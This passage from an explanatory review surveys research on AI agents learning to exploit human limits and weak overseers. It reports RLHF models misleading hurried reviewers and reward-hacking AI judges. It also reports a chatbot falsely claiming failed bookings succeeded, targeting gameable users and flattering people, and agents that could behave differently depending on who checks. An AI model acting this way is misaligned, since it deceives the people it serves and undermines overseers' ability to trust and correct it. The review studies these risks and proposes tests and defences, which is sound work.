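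Reviewers used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort does not explain the result. The error rate rose for at least 71% of reviewers in every condition, so a few gullible people did not cause it either. After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked more relevant, though some of it was invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the reviewers' own tests.

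Training with the task-specific reward cut the chance that a reviewer would reject a wrong answer to a reading question from 59% to 35%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

### An overseer that could not see the story

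*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original study's code and found that the reading task had been almost impossible for the model, because the program cut each passage to under 500 tokens. Using another language model, the paper estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

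The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they switched to a newer language model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the passage cut as in the original, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, while the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

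Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had intended these restrictions, because human evaluators realistically have limited information. Chandna and colleagues consider the restrictions bugs, since the original paper did not mention them and a developer would normally avoid them. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were also too long for the model's input, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training for that task.

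Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the tests with people, so the reviewers' measured errors still stand. The new explanation for them is that the model usually had no way to find the right answer, and its overseer had almost no chance of detecting a wrong one. The original study shows that training under such an overseer can produce mistakes that deceive people who have the source in front of them. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, although Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead people exists and that training on user feedback has led production systems to do so.

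We also don't know how many of the extra errors came from the time limit, because Wen and colleagues did not show the same arguments to reviewers with and without one. People without a limit had found the correct answers, which suggests that more time would help.

### Exploits that work on AI judges

An agent trained under an AI judge that never changes can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as in victim-play against the frozen KataGo. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this with mathematics questions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class under a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

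The model's accuracy rose at first and then declined, while its reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward. For instance, the model learned to write comments as though it were the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete. The comments resemble the nonsense in the example, and a person marking the same solution would probably find them strange.

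A stronger judge prevents only some exploits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, describes training on medical answers that a judge scored against a rubric, or list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. Under a strong judge, it showed no such growth. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric accurately, but the rubric was a poor measure of answer quality.

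*Checking the Checkers* also covers judges that reason before giving a verdict. Training with judges that skipped this step led to reward hacking at every judge size. Models trained with reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the more trusted judge used for evaluation. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges. The trained models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two. An overseer's weakness therefore matters only if the agent finds it, and millions of games of self-play had likewise missed the cyclic attack.

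### Training with small verifiers, testing with people

None of those experiments measured whether people could check the resulting answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did so with school mathematics problems. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Training went through several rounds:

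1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover learned by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the helpful role it aimed for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's examples and started the next round from the original models.

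The sneaky role gives the verifier practice with convincing mistakes. In theory, a perfect verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong solution from any prover. In practice, the researchers checked whether the verifier was improving, and found that the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to deceive it.

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They excluded four reviewers whose results were no better than chance, which left almost 16,000 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. Training with a small AI overseer had made answers easier for hurried people to check, even though no person took part in the training.

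OpenAI researchers rewarded a comparison model only for correct final answers. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew long and, late in training, almost unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people short of time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. The automatic grader knew the right answers, so no overseer could have checked them better, but it didn't reward the model for writing solutions that people could follow. A strong overseer can therefore reduce the number of faults in a model's work and still make the remaining ones harder for a person to catch.

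The size of the verifier seems to matter for a similar reason. The method worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when it used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. A large verifier may also be able to follow arguments that people can't.

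The evidence from human reviewers on large verifiers and sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten reviewers worked through the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The reviewers became worse at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds. If this result holds up, some errors that survive a well-trained AI verifier are also the hardest for people to find. The main study limited each person to four hours to prevent fatigue, so it tested the effects of haste but not those of exhaustion.

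The helpful prover's solutions were more readable, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model, the solver, to find the right answer and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution for a small verifier without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the earlier way. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

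### Debate before human judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and the overseer acts as judge and picks one. The hope is that a debater can expose an error in its opponent's answer that the judge would have missed alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For each turn, a debater wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and another language model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Like training with an AI overseer, this selection optimises arguments for an AI's approval before people see them, though it doesn't train the debater.

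| Judge | Without help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and those cases caused most of the damage. With language models as judges, stronger selection for persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate with one adviser and more accurate with two debaters, so persuasiveness is a danger mainly when nobody argues back. The tests with people compared formats, not levels of selection, so they can't confirm that this holds for human judges. The judges also lacked information, which is different from lacking attention or memory.

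A larger study with newer models found a smaller benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, selecting participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among AI judges without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with the same debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed significance. An argument that corrects people may therefore do little for an AI judge, or even mislead it, and its effect on one AI does not predict its effect on another.

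AI judges can differ from people even when told to imitate them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), language models role-played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs while judging debates about COVID-19. They were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Higher accuracy makes them better overseers but less faithful stand-ins, since they would penalise some faults that the people they imitate would miss.

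Debate can also be part of training. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and earned a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under the judge alone and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. But when critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words, which also limited how well the critic could explain subtle errors. No people judged the results.

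### Too many claims to check

People also form opinions from AI answers without trying to check them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

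The experiments measured changes in opinion, which could have two explanations. A person in conversation can't verify dozens of claims as they arrive, so the replies may have exploited limited attention. But relevant facts can also persuade a reader who has time to check them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some participants a checked list of the claims and see how much of the persuasive effect remains. An AI overseer with good sources could check each claim and penalise the false ones, but not if it scored only how persuasive a reply was.

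### When a person takes over from the AI

If developers train an agent under an AI overseer and then have people check its work, the switch alone doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The buried slip from the example would now succeed, but the agent has learned not to make it and gets no new reward for trying unless developers continue training it on users' ratings. People mainly face the faults that the AI missed. Some will be as obvious as comments written in the judge's voice. The greatest dangers to them are subtle flaws that both overseers miss and answers that only an AI can follow.

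A reviewer's past success rate is a poor guide to how well they will review the finished agent's answers, because training can change which errors remain, as it did for Wen and colleagues' reviewers. Developers should measure how often reviewers catch errors in the finished agent's answers, under the time limits they will have in practice.

Adding people during training helps only if the agent can't tell who is checking. Suppose the AI checks 80% of the answers and hurried people check the rest. If the agent doesn't know which overseer it has, the buried slip has a 74% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and training suppresses it. If the agent can tell them apart, the chance is only 10% when a person is checking, so training rewards it for making the slip only in front of people. It would keep doing so after people took over all the checking.

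Having a person and an AI check the same answer avoids this problem, as long as they miss different things. The study by Carro and colleagues suggests that adding more judges is not enough by itself. Expanding a panel from three copies of one language model to seven did not significantly improve its verdicts. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not help panels of identical ones.

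## How could such a strategy appear after training against copies has ended?

If nothing about an agent changes after self-play, it will treat people as it treated its copies. To start exploiting human limits, it needs both information about people and a reason to use it. A chess engine trained to win has a reason to set traps that people overlook, but it may lack information about which traps those are. A chatbot may be able to explain how scammers rush their victims but have no reason to rush anyone itself.

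An agent can learn about human limitations from people, through further training or from their behaviour in a single game or conversation. Designers can also put a model of human behaviour into the agent's search. A language model may have this information from the start, because people have written so much about their own weaknesses.

### Training on people's reactions

In further training, the agent interacts with people, so a strategy that works on them earns reward and becomes more common. If the agent has almost abandoned the strategy, it rarely tries it, so the strategy can be slow to return. Chatbots have an advantage here because they can get a huge number of human reactions from users marking replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

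*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such ratings by training a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with another language model that played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the chatbot learned to imitate the best-rated sixteenth and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. It had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging simulated therapy clients to drink, gamble or steal if that was what they wanted to hear. In another setting, it had to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it.

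The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users, whom they called gameable, approved of harmful replies. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while answering nearly everyone else properly. It could recognise gameable users from clues in their profiles, such as a habit of following the therapist's suggestions without question.

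In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, but all of them started with the same profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so about 79% of the harmful conversations were with gameable users. If only 2% of users were gameable and the chatbot behaved harmfully at the same rates, that share would fall to 7%. Most of its harmful replies would then earn poor ratings, and training would make it more cautious. Targeting a small minority therefore requires clearer clues than targeting half the users.

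Two defences had limited success. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

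These results show that the mechanism works on simulated people, but the simulated users were gullible or lacked information, not slow, inattentive or forgetful.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

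OpenAI's tests before the release did not include one for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

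The episode is good evidence that training on real people's reactions can reinforce behaviour that is bad for them. It is weaker evidence about human limits. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. People may also enjoy agreement when they are rested and paying full attention. Researchers could test this by asking users to rate the same replies again a week later, with time to think. If users withdrew their approval, the update probably benefited from hasty ratings. The study by Wen and colleagues is closer to the case in question because its reviewers were hurried, although it did not vary the time limit.

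Delayed ratings could also be a defence, because they give people time to discover that a booking doesn't exist or that an impulsive decision was a mistake. Another defence is to conceal who gives the ratings. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Developers can also compare how an agent behaves toward different groups of users, since an average over all users would hide harm to 2% of them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when user tests look good.

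### Adapting within one interaction

An agent can also change its behaviour without further training if its policy takes the history of the interaction as an input. Suppose one person in five is forgetful. Forgetful people have a 60% chance of asking a question the agent has already answered, and other people have a 10% chance. After one repeated question, the chance that the person is forgetful rises from 20% to 60%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 90%. The agent could then give reminders or start contradicting what it said earlier.

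Self-play gives an agent little reason to learn such inferences, because its copies don't differ in these ways. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied how the ability develops in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

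The researchers trained agents in half their games against other learning agents and in half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits. These agents came to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended up defecting, which the researchers say is because they had no incentive to learn to work out how different opponents behave. In a separate test, an agent trained on the simple programs worked out each opponent's habits during the game and switched to a best response.

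That adaptability was a weakness. When the researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. People also adapt to whoever they are dealing with, so an agent might be able to extort them in the same way, but the experiment involved only programs.

Large language models can already pick up some patterns during a game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game was 300 rounds against one of 15 bots with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. A weaker model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the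 games went on.

The researchers also searched for short programs that predicted each player's choices. The program that fitted people best tracked how often the opponent played each shape. The best-fitting programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which shape the opponent had played just before. This suggests that the models kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than people did, although a program can predict a player's choices without working the same way as the player.

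People are much harder to predict than these bots, which followed their fixed rules 90% of the time. The person in the earlier example throws rock 40% of the time after a certain result. An agent would need about 280 of those rounds before its average gain was twice the typical effect of luck. If that result came up in a third of all rounds, the agent would have to play more than 800 rounds in total. In a short interaction, an agent may therefore never detect a weak habit unless it already knows what to look for.

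*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma noticed a change in the opponent's strategy within a few rounds, but adapted less well than people did. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) points out that a model can win a repeated game by tracking how often its opponent chooses each action, without inferring what the opponent believes. A record of past actions could be enough to exploit a habit, but from that record alone the agent would not know that the habit came from tiredness or be able to predict what the person would do after a rest.

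Negotiation experiments show that a model can understand what the other side wants and still fail to benefit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models bargained over ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood this information early. Yet when only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had it. Informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. Requiring the models to state what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient.

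Two systems have adapted to real people within an interaction. The misleading assistant tested by Musaffar and colleagues timed its lies using a model of each team's trust, and the Overcooked agent trained by Zhang and colleagues adjusted to its partner's skill. But their designers had prepared them to adapt, by giving the assistant the trust model and training the Overcooked agent with partners of varied skill. It is still conjecture that an agent could work out for itself that a person is tired or forgetful and exploit this.

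Designers can make such adaptation harder by withholding the clues it relies on. An agent that receives no information about reply times can't tell a slow person from a quick one, and clearing its memory between conversations prevents it from building a profile. Both measures have a drawback, because an agent could use the same clues to slow down or repeat itself for someone who is struggling.

### Searching with a human model

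The agent's search can also change how it treats people, even if its network stays the same. If *V*(*a*, *b*) is the network's estimate of the position after the agent's move *a* and the opponent's reply *b*, an ordinary search values the move at

min over *b* of *V*(*a*, *b*).

With a human model *h*, the search can instead average over the replies that a person might choose:

Σ *h*(*b* | *a*) · *V*(*a*, *b*).

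The trap from the earlier example is worth −0.1 by the first formula and 0.2 by the second, if the human model predicts that people overlook it three times in ten. So the agent starts setting the trap as soon as someone switches the search to the second formula. If the trap takes several moves to work, the search must use the human model at each of the person's turns, because an estimate learned in self-play is based on strong replies from the point where the search applies it.

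Joshi's search-contempt improved the chess engine Leela's results against people online by limiting how well its search expects an opponent to reply, although Leela had also trained against imitations of people. Hamade and colleagues built a chess agent, the expector, that needed no training of its own. It tricked weak opponents by combining a strong engine with Maia's predictions of human moves, but those opponents were also versions of Maia rather than people. Designers have also used search during play to help people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an agent for a cooperative game that searches while playing with people to correct its severe mistakes, and the search keeps it close to a policy trained to work well with human partners.

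In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to conversation. They first had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times, each able to see the earlier negotiations. In most cases, results hardly improved. The researchers then added a search step in which the agent proposed five strategies before each message. A second language model used the past negotiations to imitate the opponent, so the agent could simulate the rest of the negotiation under each strategy and choose the best. When they repeated the test with three other models, the average reward rose in all twelve combinations of model, game and role. The opponents were all language models, so nobody has yet shown that this works against people.

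The results depend on how accurately the model predicts the opponent. Liu and colleagues proved that, when rewards run from 0 to 1, the error in a plan's simulated value is at most the sum of the model's errors in predicting the opponent's turns. With five such turns and 4% of the probability misplaced at each, the value could be wrong by as much as 0.2, which could make a losing trap look worthwhile. More search doesn't solve this problem. *Know your Enemy* (2023), on search in the video game Pommerman, explains that a search with a fixed opponent model cannot settle on the best strategy if the real opponent behaves differently.

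Chess models of human play can reflect some of the effects of time. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that adding search to Maia made its predictions of human moves more accurate, especially in slower games. For players rated 1,900 to 1,999, the improvement grew from about 0.8 percentage points in the fastest games to about 2 in the slowest. This suggests that a human model should look further ahead when people have more time. *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search* describes Allie, a chess program that also imitates how long people think before moving. Its designers wanted a humanlike player, but a stronger engine could use such predictions to look for moves that would run down a person's clock.

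Safety training of the original agent can't reliably prevent this, because anyone who can run the agent may be able to add a human model later. An evaluator who tests only the agent's ordinary search would miss the traps. Developers therefore need to test the complete system and repeat the tests whenever the search changes. They could also restrict access to accurate human models, but this would be hard in chess, where anyone can collect millions of human games from public websites.

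### Knowledge from text

A language model learns from human writing before any training by reinforcement or self-play. That writing includes research on vigilance and working memory, advice for salespeople, warnings about scams and guides to chess traps such as the Stafford Gambit. A game engine trained from scratch has only the rules and its own games, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that such an engine predicts human moves poorly. AlphaStar was between these cases because it started with replays of human matches but no written explanation of why people lose.

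Several studies suggest that language models have learned a good deal about how people behave. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper which found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. In the rock-paper-scissors study, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used a language model to write programs that predicted each player's choices about as well as a neural network trained on the same data. The language model could draw on existing theories of human play, but the researchers also tested its programs on thousands of real choices and fitted them to that data, so the result doesn't show how much the model had learned about people from text alone.

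That knowledge can also be wrong. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) cites earlier work that found language models assume people are more rational than they are. A model with this bias would underestimate how often people overlook things and might reject a trap that would have worked. It would also make mistakes if it used its own behaviour to predict people's, because the programs that best predicted the language models were worse at predicting people.

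A model's choice of words can influence decisions even without training to exploit people or a plan to influence them. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that the way models presented information changed people's decisions 27.58% of the time on average, and did so harmfully 2.81% of the time. Wording alone could affect decisions even when the models had to use the same information.

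The largest test with real people, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. In it, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read information cards, and the rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one answer. In some conversations, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. In others, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive people.

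The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The model used at least one of them in 8.8% of its replies even when it had only the goal, and in 30.3% when it was instructed to manipulate.

The extra manipulation did not make the model significantly more persuasive on policy, although both versions generally changed people's views more than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. The model could produce these tactics on request, but the ones it used were not reliably the ones that worked. Success in one area also didn't predict success in another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health.

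These findings show that a language model can use manipulative tactics on real people without special training on their reactions. They don't show where the model learned the tactics, because Gemini 3 Pro had other training after learning from text. They also provide little evidence about tactics that exploit slowness, inattention or forgetfulness. The closest is false urgency, which pushes people to decide before they have had time to think. Researchers could test for knowledge of human limits by giving a model trained only on text a persuasion task with hurried and unhurried people, and checking whether it chooses different tactics for each group.

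Knowledge from text can also speed up learning from people's reactions. By the earlier formula for the speed of learning, a chatbot that used a tactic in 8.8% of its replies would at first learn it about 80 times faster than an agent that used it once in a thousand. From the start, a language model could produce examples of the tactic for people to reward, whereas self-play might leave a game engine with almost none.

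Removing this knowledge would be difficult and would make the model less useful. Tutoring requires knowing that students forget, and helping people avoid scams requires knowing how scams work. Developers have more control over what the model uses the knowledge for, through the goals they give it and the behaviour they reward in later training.

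## Can tests with simulated human limits find these strategies in advance?

Before releasing an agent, developers could train a copy of it against a program with a simulated human limit to look for strategies that exploit that limit. This test could find some of them, but only if the program makes the kinds of mistakes that people make. Nobody appears to have run the full test, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

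### The test step by step

1. Freeze the finished agent and make two copies of it.
2. Build a constrained party, meaning an opponent or overseer with one human limit, such as a reaction delay, a restricted view or a short memory. Build an unconstrained party that is identical except for the limit.
3. Train one copy against the constrained party and the other, for just as long, against the unconstrained party.
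4. Test the original agent and both copies against both parties.
5. If the copy that met the constrained party does especially well against it, work out which strategy is responsible. Then try that strategy on people with and without the limit.

The original agent's results show whether it already exploits the limit. The copies show what it could learn. The copy that trained against the unconstrained party shows how much of the improvement comes from extra practice alone. Both copies should explore more than usual so that they try strategies the agent has almost abandoned.

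A reaction delay is the easiest limit to simulate, since designers of game agents already know how to delay actions. A restricted view can stand in for limited attention. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that limited time, attention or care can have the same effect as hiding information from a person who in principle has all of it.

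Whether a test finds a strategy can depend on which information the tester hides. Suppose an overseer reads half of each ten-paragraph answer and catches every fault in the paragraphs it reads. In the earlier example, a fault benefited the agent only if the chance of detection was below 20%. If the overseer chooses five paragraphs at random, every fault has a 50% chance of detection, so none benefits the agent. Now suppose the overseer's attention fades, so that its chance of reading a paragraph falls steadily from 90% for the first to 10% for the last. It still reads half the answer on average, but a fault in either of the last two paragraphs now benefits the agent. A test that hid random paragraphs would miss the strategy of putting faults at the end.

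### A worked example

Suppose people must approve an agent's answers, and its developers want to know whether it could learn to exploit reviewers' haste. The developers build two simulated reviewers that both read 240 words a minute. One has a five-minute limit, so it can read only 1,200 words, and the other has no limit. They train a copy of the agent under the reviewer with the limit, then show both reviewers wrong answers from before and after the training.

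| Simulated reviewer | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| No time limit | 30% | 34% | 4 points |

The time limit accounts for 21 of the 25 points of the increase. The other 4 come from wrong answers becoming more convincing even to a reviewer who reads everything. Without the unhurried reviewer for comparison, the developers would have attributed all 25 points to the time limit.

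The estimate needs a fair number of answers. If each percentage comes from 400 wrong answers, the 95% range for the 21 points is about 12 to 30. With 100 answers each, it is about 2 to 40. A hurried reviewer would probably approve more wrong answers than an unhurried one even before the training, so the developers should measure each reviewer's increase from its own starting rate. They could also repeat the test with time limits of two, ten and twenty minutes. If haste is the cause, the effect should shrink as reviewers get more time.

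The copy trained under the unhurried reviewer shows whether training under a careful overseer is enough to produce the strategy. It is enough if that copy's wrong answers also do much better with the hurried reviewer than before. If they don't, the agent learned the strategy only when it had a hurried reviewer to exploit.

The developers then show the same answers to people and randomly give each person either five minutes or no time limit. If approval of wrong answers rises from 30% to 42% among the hurried people and from 30% to 33% among the others, the time limit accounts for 9 of the 12 points. The strategy would then work on people, but less than half as well as on the simulated reviewer.

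### Programs that forget like people

Language models have too good a memory to play the constrained party well, though they are the obvious candidates. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat twenty. Telling the models to imitate a participant in an experiment made no difference on this task, and reminding them that people have limited memory made only a few more humanlike. In a task that involved tracking who lives in which city, both instructions made GPT-5.4 less humanlike.

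A built-in limit worked better. The researchers gave each model a store with four slots, in line with Cowan's estimate of four chunks. The model read the material, wrote a summary in each slot, and answered from the slots alone. This raised one small model's result for repeating digits by 0.61 on a scale where 1 means that the model's scores have the same distribution as people's. It made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6's result for factual questions about a passage, possibly because the store limits the number of summaries but not how much each one contains.

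Even when the scores became more human, the pattern of forgetting often did not. This is a serious problem for this kind of test because an agent exploits particular lapses. If people tend to forget the order of events while the program tends to forget names, an agent trained against the program will learn to exploit the wrong lapse.

Instructions also fail to make models read like children. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken, and told the models to answer like a typical fifth-grader. The models answered between 95.6% and 98.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.7% for the pupils. Random guessing matched the pupils' spread of scores more closely than any of these models did. The gap narrowed when Balog and Bakken limited how many statements from the text a model could retain for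 the questions.

Some models have the opposite fault, making mistakes where people make few. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, compared 54 openly available models with people on 13 psychological tasks. The models often resembled people in which conditions they found harder, but their errors differed:

| Task | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
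| Repeat three digits backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |
| Name a colour while ignoring a conflicting word | 92.5% | 55.5% |

An agent trained against such a model could learn to confuse it by using short reversed numbers, which people handle with little difficulty. The comparison also left out timing and reaction times, and in many of the tasks the earlier material stayed visible to the models. It therefore can't show whether the models would imitate a person who is slow or has to rely on memory.

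Training on human choices does not necessarily produce human limits. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Critics also told O'Grady (2025) that it recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed.

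Musslick (2025) explains how a model can predict people well and still be a poor substitute for them. A model that sees a person's earlier choices may forecast the next one accurately, yet behave implausibly when it produces a sequence of choices by itself. A simulated opponent has to produce such a sequence, and its early mistakes can lead it into situations that people would rarely reach.

### Simulated customers and writers

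Memory is only one part of how people deal with an AI system. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The people and the simulators played the same customers, each with a given problem such as changing a flight or returning an order, and they all dealt with the same AI agent.

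The simulators were too cooperative. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. On an overall index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

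Simulated customers who are too cooperative could make a test miss some exploits and overrate others. The test can't detect a strategy of wearing people down until they give up if the simulated customer never gets impatient. A customer who rarely objects may also accept an excuse that most people would challenge, which would make a useless trick look effective.

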